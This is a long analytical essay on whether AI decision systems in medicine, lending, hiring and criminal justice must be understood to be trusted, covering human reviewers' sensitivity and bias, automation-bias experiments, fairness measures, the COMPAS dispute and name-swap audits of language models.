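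Images are a harder case for Rudin. Grote notes that almost all recent breakthroughs in medical AI have come from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. He thinks simple models may not be feasible for much of this work and puts more hope in networks with some interpretable parts, such as one that compares mammograms with earlier cases, as radiologists do. Rudin also thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. If an interpretable model performs as well as an opaque one, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one. If it performs worse, someone has to weigh the extra missed cancers against any benefit of interpretability.

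### From one hospital to the next

A system's record in one place may also be a poor predictor of its performance in another. Grote raises this objection to London's comparison of AI systems with medicines. If a drug trial includes enough patients of every relevant kind, doctors can often expect similar effects outside the trial. But a model can fail in another hospital in the same city because the staff label their data differently, use another camera or treat different patients. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but when a hospital in Thailand tried it, poor lighting made many of the images unusable.

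Models can also succeed for reasons that hold in only one place. Grote describes a study of networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many were highly accurate, but they relied on things like text markers on the images and the position of the patients' shoulders. Those clues could be useless or misleading at a hospital that marked its X-rays or positioned its patients differently.

Grote thinks transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings. Developers could instead train the model on larger and more varied data, or try to remove the misleading clues. He doubts that either would be enough alone in medicine, where privacy rules limit the supply of data and there are too many possible clues to remove.

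Each hospital can also test a system on its own patients before using it, and keep testing it afterwards. That would have caught the lighting problem in Thailand, and would probably catch a model that depended on another hospital's text markers. It would not have caught the asthma problem, because a second hospital that also sent its asthmatic patients to intensive care would have found the model just as accurate as the first did.

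### When an accurate system leads to worse decisions

Buijsman makes a different objection to the reliability argument. A patient needs the final decision to be right, and in high-stakes settings a person usually makes that decision after seeing the system's output. Suppose a system gives the right answer in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A doctor overrules it in 20 cases, but the system was right in 16 of them. She has corrected four errors and introduced 16, leaving 78 right decisions. If she would have got 80 right by herself, using the system has made her decisions worse, even though it is more accurate than she is.

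Experiments have found that people do ignore good advice and follow bad advice, although it is less clear that explanations would stop them. Either way, Buijsman is right that a hospital that has measured only the system's accuracy does not know how accurate its doctors will be when they use it. Better measurement can address this problem too. The trials London prefers would test doctors and the system together by comparing patients whose doctors had the system with patients whose doctors did not. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, his argument about outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

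He adds that a decision procedure has to improve over time. When something goes wrong, people ask why it happened and who should fix it, and an opaque system can leave them without an answer. Sometimes the pattern of errors is enough to suggest the cause. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, anyone could guess that the colour and shape were to blame, but subtler errors are harder to diagnose.

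Buijsman discusses a proposal to let people who object to a decision suggest a different rule, which the organisation would then test against the existing one. He replies that with an opaque model, nobody knows exactly what the existing rule is. An applicant might find another model that approves her, but that alone would not justify switching to it. The organisation would need to know what the first model got wrong in her case.

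This part of his argument has less evidence behind it. An organisation can learn that one model makes fewer mistakes than another without knowing why. But the pneumonia model illustrates his point. Raising the risk for asthmatic patients would have made it less accurate on the hospital records. The researchers could justify that change only because they understood why so many of those patients had survived.

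### Giving opaque systems a different role

Buijsman proposes using opaque systems for high-stakes decisions in roles where a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system. He draws on three cases.

The first is a system for suspected sepsis. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, whereas most such systems would estimate how likely a patient is to have the condition. The doctor orders the tests and reaches a diagnosis from results she knows how to read. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that aims such as contesting a decision depend on understanding why it is correct, rather than how the algorithm works. This use of the system meets that standard, since a colleague can check the diagnosis against the test results. However, the system might never suggest a useful test. The doctor's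 reasons may look complete without it, and she will notice the omission only if she can still choose tests for herself, as Buijsman acknowledges.

A Swedish breast screening study replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI system. The remaining radiologist and the system read the images independently, and as Buijsman describes it, a woman went for further tests if either flagged her images. This saved work and found more cancers. Doctors based the diagnosis on the further tests, so they did not need to explain the system's output. But if only the system had flagged a woman, they could not tell her why she needed those tests. There is also a risk for women the system does not flag. With only one radiologist, the diagnosis of the German woman whom Transpara scored 2 would have depended on which of the two doctors read her images.

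In the third case, a health insurer's system can approve claims, but only employees can reject them. The insurer regularly checks some of the automatic payments, and employees approve many of the claims they receive. But they know the system did not approve these claims, which may make them more suspicious. People whose claims go to employees also wait longer, and nobody can tell them why the system did not approve their claims.

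The same approach could have made the pneumonia model much safer. Hospitals could have admitted every patient it rated high-risk and had doctors assess the others without seeing the score. A doctor who knew that asthma was dangerous would then have assessed any asthmatic patient with a misleadingly low score. But only about 11% of the patients in the records died, so doctors would still have had to assess most patients. The project aimed to decide more accurately who could safely stay out of hospital, and the model would not have helped with that decision.

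Buijsman's proposal works best when a person has the time and ability to make the decision well without the system, and can catch the system's most harmful errors. It fails when people need the system because they cannot make the judgement themselves. Grote mentions a deep learning model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from a patient's health records. Doctors would struggle to match it because it draws on so many variables. A doctor who can respond to its warning with a harmless test is in the same position as the doctor with the sepsis system. But if she has to change a treatment before any test could confirm the danger, the model's record may be her only reason to do so.

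*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) argues that reliability does not provide the moral justification such a step needs, and that organisations must build sound human procedures around the model's outputs. For the kidney model, that could mean agreeing in advance which treatments a warning may change and who is responsible for the result. The record would also have to show how patients fared when doctors in that hospital acted on the warnings, since relying on a high score on old records would repeat the mistake of the pneumonia project.

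## Must a human reviewer understand the system to catch its errors?

A good record shows how often a system is wrong, but not which of its outputs are wrong. Hospitals, banks and public agencies usually have a person check the outputs for errors before anyone acts on them. This reviewer may be able to catch errors without understanding the system, just as a teacher can spot a wrong mark on a test without knowing who or what gave it. Many policies nonetheless assume that the reviewer has to understand the system.

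### What an overseer has to know

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it
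- self-control: she can decide on that action and carry it out, which she may not manage if she is exhausted or the job is so dull that her mind wanders
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

On this account, an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. However closely she watches, she is not responsible if her stop button does nothing or her employer ignores her objections by default.

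Understanding is part of epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues say the overseer must understand well enough what the system is doing, what state it is in, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would achieve. She can be unsure or even ignorant about the rest. She mostly needs to understand the system's abilities and limits and know the place where it works. Someone overseeing a factory robot has to see that its arm is about to hit a worker and know how to stop it, but she does not have to know why the arm moved.

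Explanations of the system are only one way to give the reviewer this knowledge. Sterz and colleagues also list practice with known errors, expertise in the task, inputs and outputs that people can read easily, and software that picks out the cases most in need of review. Time pressure and tiredness make it harder for her to catch errors. So does seeing the system's answer first, because people then tend to notice the evidence that fits it.

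### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study how people decide whether they have heard a faint tone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for errors in AI outputs. Errors here include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Objecting to a wrong output counts as a hit, and objecting to a right one counts as a false alarm.

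The theory separates two things that a simple count of caught errors mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reviewer distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias, written c, is how much evidence she needs before she objects. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer objects to right and wrong outputs equally often. The value of c is positive if she leans towards accepting outputs and negative if she leans towards objecting.

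Suppose Anna and Ben each review 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Right outputs rejected | 180 of 900 (20%) | about 77 of 900 (8.5%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Response bias, c | 0.16 | 0.69 |

Anna catches more errors than Ben, but only because she objects more readily. Neither is better at telling errors from correct outputs. If Ben objected as readily as Anna, he would catch about as many errors and raise about as many false alarms.

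Anna catches 20 more errors but also makes about 103 more needless objections, so she is the better reviewer only if a missed error does more than about five times as much harm as a needless objection. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the general rule that reviewers should demand more evidence before objecting when errors are rare or false alarms are harmful, and less when a missed error would do great harm.

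Understanding a system makes a reviewer a better judge of its outputs only if it raises d′, the reviewer's ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. A manager who tells a reviewer to be more critical changes only c, the reviewer's threshold for calling an output wrong. An explanation that makes the reviewer trust the system more also changes only c.

Anna can also have high sensitivity without knowing anything about the system. Suppose she decides each yes-or-no case herself, gets 80% right, and objects whenever she and the system disagree. When the system is wrong, she disagrees exactly when she is right, so her hit rate is 80%. When the system is right, she disagrees only when she is wrong, so her false-alarm rate is 20%. That gives a d′ of 1.68, higher than either reviewer's in the table. In practice her d′ would probably be lower, because people and AI systems often find the same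 cases difficult.

### Why one case rarely looks unfair

A later scan may show whether a diagnosis was right, but there is no comparable test of whether a hiring recommendation was fair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can look for unfair outputs. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether an employer's overseer would be bound by the developer's standard. If her own standard differs, an objection that is correct by her standard could be a false alarm by the developer's.

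Even with an agreed standard, a single case usually doesn't provide the comparison needed to reveal discrimination. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant but does not know how he treats other people. Group membership also tends to correlate with other factors. A landlord may have turned down a Muslim applicant because of his religion, or because another applicant documented his finances better.

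A loan officer faces the same difficulty. Suppose a model refuses men whose debts exceed 40% of their income and women whose debts exceed 35%. The officer reviews the refusal of a woman whose debts are 37% of her income. It looks reasonable because her debts are high, and he might well have refused her himself, so deciding the case independently would not expose the problem. He needs either a man with the same finances to compare her with or knowledge of the model's two limits, and her file provides neither. Statistics on many decisions can supply the comparison, which is why Gaube and colleagues assign responsibility for group fairness to the people who monitor a system over days or weeks.

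Jakob and colleagues tested how people judge bias when they have a clear standard. Participants learned a rule for deciding which employees deserved a pay rise. They then saw employees' names, portraits, performance scores and pay decisions, and flagged the decisions they suspected of bias. Although the rule told them which decisions were undeserved, they needed less evidence to blame discrimination when a case matched the usual picture of gender discrimination. Whether the decision harmed the employee also had a large effect on how much evidence they needed, but only a small effect on how well they told biased decisions from unbiased ones. The decisions came from human supervisors, so reviewers of an AI system may behave differently. But the result suggests that telling reviewers to watch for discrimination could lead them to object more often to cases that match their expectations, without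 making them better at finding discrimination.

### What reviewers do with wrong advice

People often use a system's answer as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence and weighing it themselves, a habit psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong. The habit is partly reasonable, since checking a system that is nearly always right rarely turns up an error. But because of it, a reviewer who knows enough to catch an error can still miss it.

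In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. The right mark was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had. The teachers didn't need to know anything about the grader to work out the right mark.

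When the mark was too low, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up about 1.4 points from the right mark on average, compared with 3 points if they had left the 5 unchanged. The average gap was 22% larger when the mark was labeled as coming from an AI system. When the mark was too high, the label made no clear difference. Teachers were more willing to leave a harsh mark in place if they thought the AI system was competent. That belief, whether it counts as understanding the system or misunderstanding it, made their reviews worse.

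Reviewers have a harder task when a system gets worse during use. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then lowered its accuracy in stages, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, then 50%, and finally 0%.

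The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six said unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Half the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the system's answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing and hoped it would keep people thinking for themselves. The accuracy of these participants' first answers barely changed as the system got worse, but they then abandoned some correct answers to agree with it. On the last ten recordings, they got 52% right, while those who saw the system's answer first got 65%. One small laboratory study does not settle whether cognitive forcing works, especially because the last ten recordings also had mismatched sound and pictures. But it shows that an independent judgement is useful only if the reviewer keeps it when it is correct.

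Nobody had to look inside the system to discover this failure. When a system is always wrong about a yes-or-no question, a doctor disagrees with it exactly as often as she is right. A hospital that logged doctors' first answers could have seen disagreements rise sharply. The doctors did not know how reliable the system currently was, and they could not easily tell from one recording at a time. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can compare results across many patients, watch for such trends.

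An AI system's errors can mislead even experienced reviewers. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

A better system may even make reviewers less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment from 2022, the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. He gave some of them AI recommendations, whose quality he varied. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the poorer one. They spent less time on the applications and more often simply picked the candidate the AI recommended.

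In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better on average than people working alone. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and in cases where the AI system was better than the people. When the people were better, adding the AI system tended to help. Giving people explanations made no significant difference.

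### Do explanations make reviewers more discerning?

An average across so many experiments could hide explanations that work. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Max Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants answered alone, saw an AI system's advice, and could then change their answers. Those who also saw an explanation were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to correct advice. But they were not significantly better at keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong, which is what an overseer has to do.

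*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) directly. The researchers gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants got no help, and others got an answer from GPT-4, with or without an explanation. The researchers chose these answers so that 70% were right. The answers did not significantly change d′, but they lowered c by 0.19, and answers with explanations lowered it by 0.34. A lower c means that people needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. People who knew more about the subject had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different.

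Another group could explore the evidence without getting a recommendation. They kept roughly the same threshold for saying yes as people working alone, but took about 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for those who got a bare recommendation. The experiment does not directly measure oversight, because a hit meant finding a theme, not an AI error. It does show how an explanation can make people more willing to say yes without improving their judgement.

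Showing people how a model works does not necessarily help them catch its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. Some saw how the model calculated each price, and others saw only the result. People who saw a transparent model with few factors were better at predicting its estimates, so they had gained some understanding of it. But people who saw a transparent model were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, such as the price it gave a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them.

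Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues report five experiments with 731 people. A simulated AI system told participants which exit a maze led to. In hard mazes, following a route the system had highlighted took much less effort than finding the way from scratch, and people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. The advantage disappeared in easy mazes and shrank when the explanation was hard to follow. Higher pay for correct answers also made people check more.

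Like the steps of a proof, the highlighted route let people check whether the answer was right without understanding the system, whether or not the system had found the answer that way. A language model that points to the sentence behind each of its claims could help a reviewer in the same way, since she can compare the claim with the sentence.

### When reviewers know that the system discriminates

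Understanding the system ought to matter more for catching discrimination than for catching wrong answers, because a single case rarely looks unfair. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested professionals who had this understanding. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

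Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Of the professionals, 460 chose without AI, 474 had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans.

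The researchers told the last group that the generic system took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed a grade for every characteristic, so that a professional could see, for example, that an applicant had lost points for being a woman. These professionals followed the generic system as often as others followed the fair one.

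Even when the two applicants' overall grades were two steps apart, the professionals chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe them as averse to the algorithm rather than subject to automation bias. But the advice still affected their choices. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. The fair system removed that preference, while the generic system reversed it and also led to discrimination against Italians.

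These professionals knew the grounds for each recommendation, but this did not stop the discrimination. However, the researchers had not asked them to stop it, and paid them according to how well the applicants they chose had performed. Following either system would have earned most of them more than their own choices did. In later interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI system.

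Sterz and colleagues warn that a manager who has to find the best candidates may not be the right person to prevent unfairness as well. In their terms, the professionals had much of the epistemic access they needed but may have lacked fitting intentions. The experiment shows that knowing about discrimination is not enough to prevent it, though the knowledge could still help someone whose job was to prevent it.

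A smaller experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal training to grant or refuse parole. Each person decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations plus a display of the system's supposed ethnic bias. People showed less ethnic and gender bias with the display than when they decided alone.

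The researchers had produced the bias figures with a random number generator, so nobody could have learned anything true about a model from them. They had also balanced the recommendations, and these were only marginally less effective without the display. The display may have worked mainly by reminding people to think about bias. A plain warning can apparently do some of this too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that people take on less of an AI system's bias when warned that it can make mistakes.

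### Green's case against relying on overseers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The last seven suggest that overseers must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh other information. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people from an algorithm's errors.

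He cites evidence that people usually overrule algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges often detain defendants whom a risk assessment recommends releasing, and many have been harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. He also cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use predictions better. Some explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in one experiment, explanations unrelated to how the algorithm worked had the same effect.

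Green also gives a reason the task is so hard. A public agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Suppose the system is right in 95% of 1,000 cases and Anna in 80%. If their errors are independent, she will object to 40 of its 50 mistakes and to 190 of its 950 correct answers, so more than four in five of her objections will be wrong. If the agency always let her overrule the system, the accuracy of the final decisions would drop from 95% to 80%.

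Green concludes that oversight policies create a false sense of security and shift blame onto front-line staff. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers who had used the system. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review, before it can use an algorithm.

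One reply, from Buijsman, is that the explanations in such experiments often gave people little understanding. The reply has merit, because nobody could have understood a model from an explanation unrelated to it, and a few highlighted words in a hotel review do not teach anyone when to expect a classifier to fail.

It does not explain away all the evidence, though. The people who saw the simple apartment model could predict its answers better, and the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study knew that the system counted gender, but this understanding did not make either group better overseers. To correct the price model's large mistakes, participants needed to know that its formula fails for unusual apartments. If Anna knew where her system fails in this way, she could tell which of her 230 objections to take seriously. The experiments did not test whether people with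 this knowledge catch more errors.

The reply is also compatible with Green's proposal. An agency has no good reason to rely on an explanation that nobody has shown to help reviewers, even if a better one might work. Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. He mentions cognitive forcing as a promising idea, and the heart-sound experiment is a reason to test it in each setting before depending on it.

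### Checks that need only knowledge of the job

Reviewers can catch many errors without understanding the system if they have their own access to the evidence. The most dependable check is to compare the output with an independent standard. A teacher can compare a mark with the sample solution, and an accountant can add up the figures again. Someone reviewing a language model's summary can look for each claim in the original document.

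Reviewers can also recognise inputs and outputs that make no sense in their field. A recruiter who listens to a garbled recording knows the transcript is unreliable, and an estate agent knows a small apartment with three bathrooms is odd. In other cases, reviewers have relevant information that the system lacks. Green mentions child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. According to one evaluation, they overrode many of the score's errors.

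Finally, reviewers can decide the case again from the same evidence, as Anna did. This works best if they are at least as good at the task as the system and commit to an answer they are prepared to defend.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists a sample solution and 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that OpenAI's o4-mini model had marked, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything by hand and found it ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know the model's strengths and weaknesses so they could focus on the answers it was likely to get wrong. This understanding would have helped but wasn't necessary, since they could have found the errors without it if they had had more time.

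Knowing the job is not enough to catch errors when the reviewer cannot judge the case herself, as with early warnings of kidney injury. She then has to rely on the system's track record or on knowing which patients it tends to be wrong about. A reviewer also cannot detect a gradual decline in the system's accuracy from single cases, but a hospital can by tracking results and how often reviewers disagree with the system.

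Expertise helps least when an output is plausible but the reason for it is unacceptable. To object to the refusal of the woman with debts of 37%, the loan officer would have to find out how the model treats a man with the same debts.

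## Does finding discrimination require understanding the model?

The loan officer had only one woman's file, but an auditor with the bank's records of several thousand decisions can compare the women with the men without knowing how the model works. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that, with proper regulation, discrimination should be easier to prove against an algorithm than against a person. Although nobody can tell what a learned model will do by reading its code, an auditor can examine the data that went into the model and test the model on as many cases as she likes. She can do neither with a human manager.

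### Comparing results across groups

The simplest measure is the selection-rate ratio, the less successful group's approval rate divided by the more successful group's. The bank approved 48% of women and 62% of men, so its ratio is 0.77. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is initial evidence of discrimination. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that the employer then has to show that its criteria relate to the job. An auditor can calculate the same ratio for loans.

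Demographic parity requires the two rates to be equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Ŷ is the decision, where 1 means approval, and A is the applicant's group. The formula means that applicants in group a and group b have the same chance of approval.

This measure ignores whether the applicants would have repaid. Equalised odds takes that into account:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

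Y is the actual outcome, where 1 means the person repays. Among people who would repay, the bank must approve the same share of each group, and it must also do so among people who would default. Nathan Srebro, one of the computer scientists who proposed this measure in 2016, told Digital Trends that "learned prediction rules are often too complex to understand". He and his colleagues wanted a test that would work even when nobody understood the rule.

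The bank can check demographic parity from its own files, but it lacks the repayment records for refused applicants that equalised odds would require.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. Northpointe, the company that sold it, based the scores on 137 questions and kept its calculations secret. The tool could still be audited because courts can often find out what happened to the people they released. ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black people in its 2016 investigation, *Machine Bias*.

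ProPublica's reporters did not need to know how COMPAS calculated its scores to look for discrimination in them. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they got the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County through Florida's open-records law. They matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, took each person's race from the sheriff's files, and looked for new arrests within two years. They had enough information on 7,214 people who had received a score before trial. The table counts medium and high scores as warnings.

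| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, but the score was a warning | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| New arrest, but the score was low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Warnings that proved right | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The first two rows show that COMPAS was far from meeting equalised odds. Northpointe defended it with the third row, which shows that warnings were correct about equally often for both groups. This standard is called predictive parity, and it meant a judge could read a score the same way whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica replied that things look very different to defendants whom the tool wrongly classed as future criminals.

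Both sides had their figures right. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews the proofs that an imperfect score generally cannot meet such standards together when the groups have different underlying rates. In ProPublica's data, 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants had a new arrest. Suppose that, in each group, COMPAS had warned about 60% of these people and 60% of its warnings had been right. Out of 1,000 Black defendants, it would have correctly warned about 309. It would also have wrongly warned about 206 of the 486 who had no new arrest, or 42%. Out of 1,000 white defendants, the same calculation gives 158 false warnings among the 606 who had no new arrest, or 26%.

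A full understanding of COMPAS would not have settled which standard should count, because that depends on which mistakes matter most and to whom. It would not have corrected the records either. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had made a mistake in selecting cases, and that this mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It affected the third row of the table but barely changed the first two. An arrest is also just a rough sign of a crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the warnings in the table look more accurate than they were.

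ProPublica could not say what caused the disparity. Northpointe told the reporters that its formula included education and employment, but not how much each counted.

### Changing only the name

A gap in approval rates between two groups may reflect differences that ought to affect the decision, rather than discrimination. Paired testing avoids this problem by using applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names got 50% more replies than those with typically Black names.

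An auditor can run the same test on an AI model thousands of times. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job advertisements and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. The models could answer only yes or no. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, invited only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points.

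The name mattered more often than the gap suggests. Llama 3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but many of these differences cancelled out. Even in a model with no gap, the name could still change many answers.

Gao and colleagues showed that the gaps exist by looking only at the models' answers, without needing to know what caused them. They suspect that companies' efforts to train bias out of their models first overshot and then improved. Their results fit this explanation, but the answers alone cannot confirm it.

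The result of an audit also depends on which output the auditor measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. They asked five language models to estimate a salary for each version, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation. All five models' salary estimates were higher for the male versions, by about 1% to 3% on average. Yet ten of the 12 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender favoured women in interview decisions. An employer who checked only the interview decisions could conclude that its system favoured women and miss the lower salary estimates for them.

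Keita and colleagues also learned part of what the salary estimates depended on. Their male versions of the résumés had male names, titles and pronouns, and also stereotypically male descriptions, such as "decisive" where the female version had "empathetic". In a further test on 300 résumés, they varied the descriptions separately from the names, titles and pronouns. They tested four models, each in the role of an ordinary recruiter and of a senior expert. The male descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations, while the male names, titles and pronouns clearly did so in only four. The researchers came to understand this part of the models' general pattern of behaviour by studying outputs, without looking at the internals.

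These audits tested models with the researchers' own instructions, and different instructions can change the result. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adding realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants. An employer therefore has to test the system it actually uses. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software to large companies, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

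### A monitor for single decisions

Paired testing can also help with one person's case. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) designed a monitor that checks each decision as an AI system makes it, using only the system's inputs and outputs. The monitor generates fictional applicants similar to the real one, runs them through the system and searches for the one whose treatment is hardest to justify.

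Someone first has to decide how to measure the difference between two applicants, and how far apart the results may be for a given difference. The monitor then calculates a fairness score:

fairness score = largest acceptable difference in results − actual difference in results

Suppose the bank decides that two applicants with the same finances should get scores within 5 points of each other. The model gives the woman with debts of 37% a score of 40. The monitor generates a hypothetical man with identical finances, and the model gives him 70. The fairness score is 5 − 30 = −25, so the monitor alerts the loan officer and shows him the hypothetical man, a comparison that was missing from the woman's file.

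There are too many possible applicants to try them all, so the monitor starts with the real applicant, changes a few details at a time and mostly keeps the changes that lower the fairness score, until its time runs out. A negative score proves that the system broke the bank's rule, but a positive score may only mean that the monitor did not find the right comparison in time.

Biewer and colleagues illustrate the monitor with an imaginary university that uses an AI system to score 4,096 applicants for a doctoral programme. The system scores one applicant, Alexa, so low that the university would normally reject her. The monitor finds that she would have scored much higher with a degree from the university ranked just below her own. The employee in charge investigates and discovers that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, unlike those at the other university. The monitor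 had no information about race, so a person had to find out what the odd result meant.

A person also has to decide whether there was a good reason for the difference. The monitor is only as good as the bank's definition of similarity. If the bank decides that applicants from different neighbourhoods are not alike, the monitor will not flag large differences in how they are treated.

### The lender that never asks about group membership

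Suppose the bank uses a model that approves everyone in postcode 1, refuses everyone else, and never uses group membership. Group A has 100 applicants, 80 of whom live in postcode 1, and group B has 100 applicants, 30 of whom live there. An auditor could run four checks.

| Check | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio | 30% ÷ 80% = 0.375 | how differently the two groups fare |
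| Attribution to group membership | 0 | how much the model uses the group label |
| Change the group, keep the postcode | no decision changes | whether the label alone affects a decision |
| Change the postcode, keep the group | every decision changes | whether the postcode affects a decision |

The ratio is less than half the four-fifths rule's minimum, but the second and third checks find nothing. Both checks are correct, because the model does not use the group label and treats members of both groups alike if they live in the same place. The ratio is low because most of group B live in places where the model selects fewer people.

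Some versions of SHAP would give a different result. The formula that Popoola and Sheppard set out credits a characteristic with the average outcome of the people who share it. The model approves 80% of group A and 55% of all applicants, so membership of group A gets half the difference, a credit of 0.125, even though the model never uses group membership. That would alert the auditor to the disparity, but she could no longer read the attribution as a measure of what the model uses.

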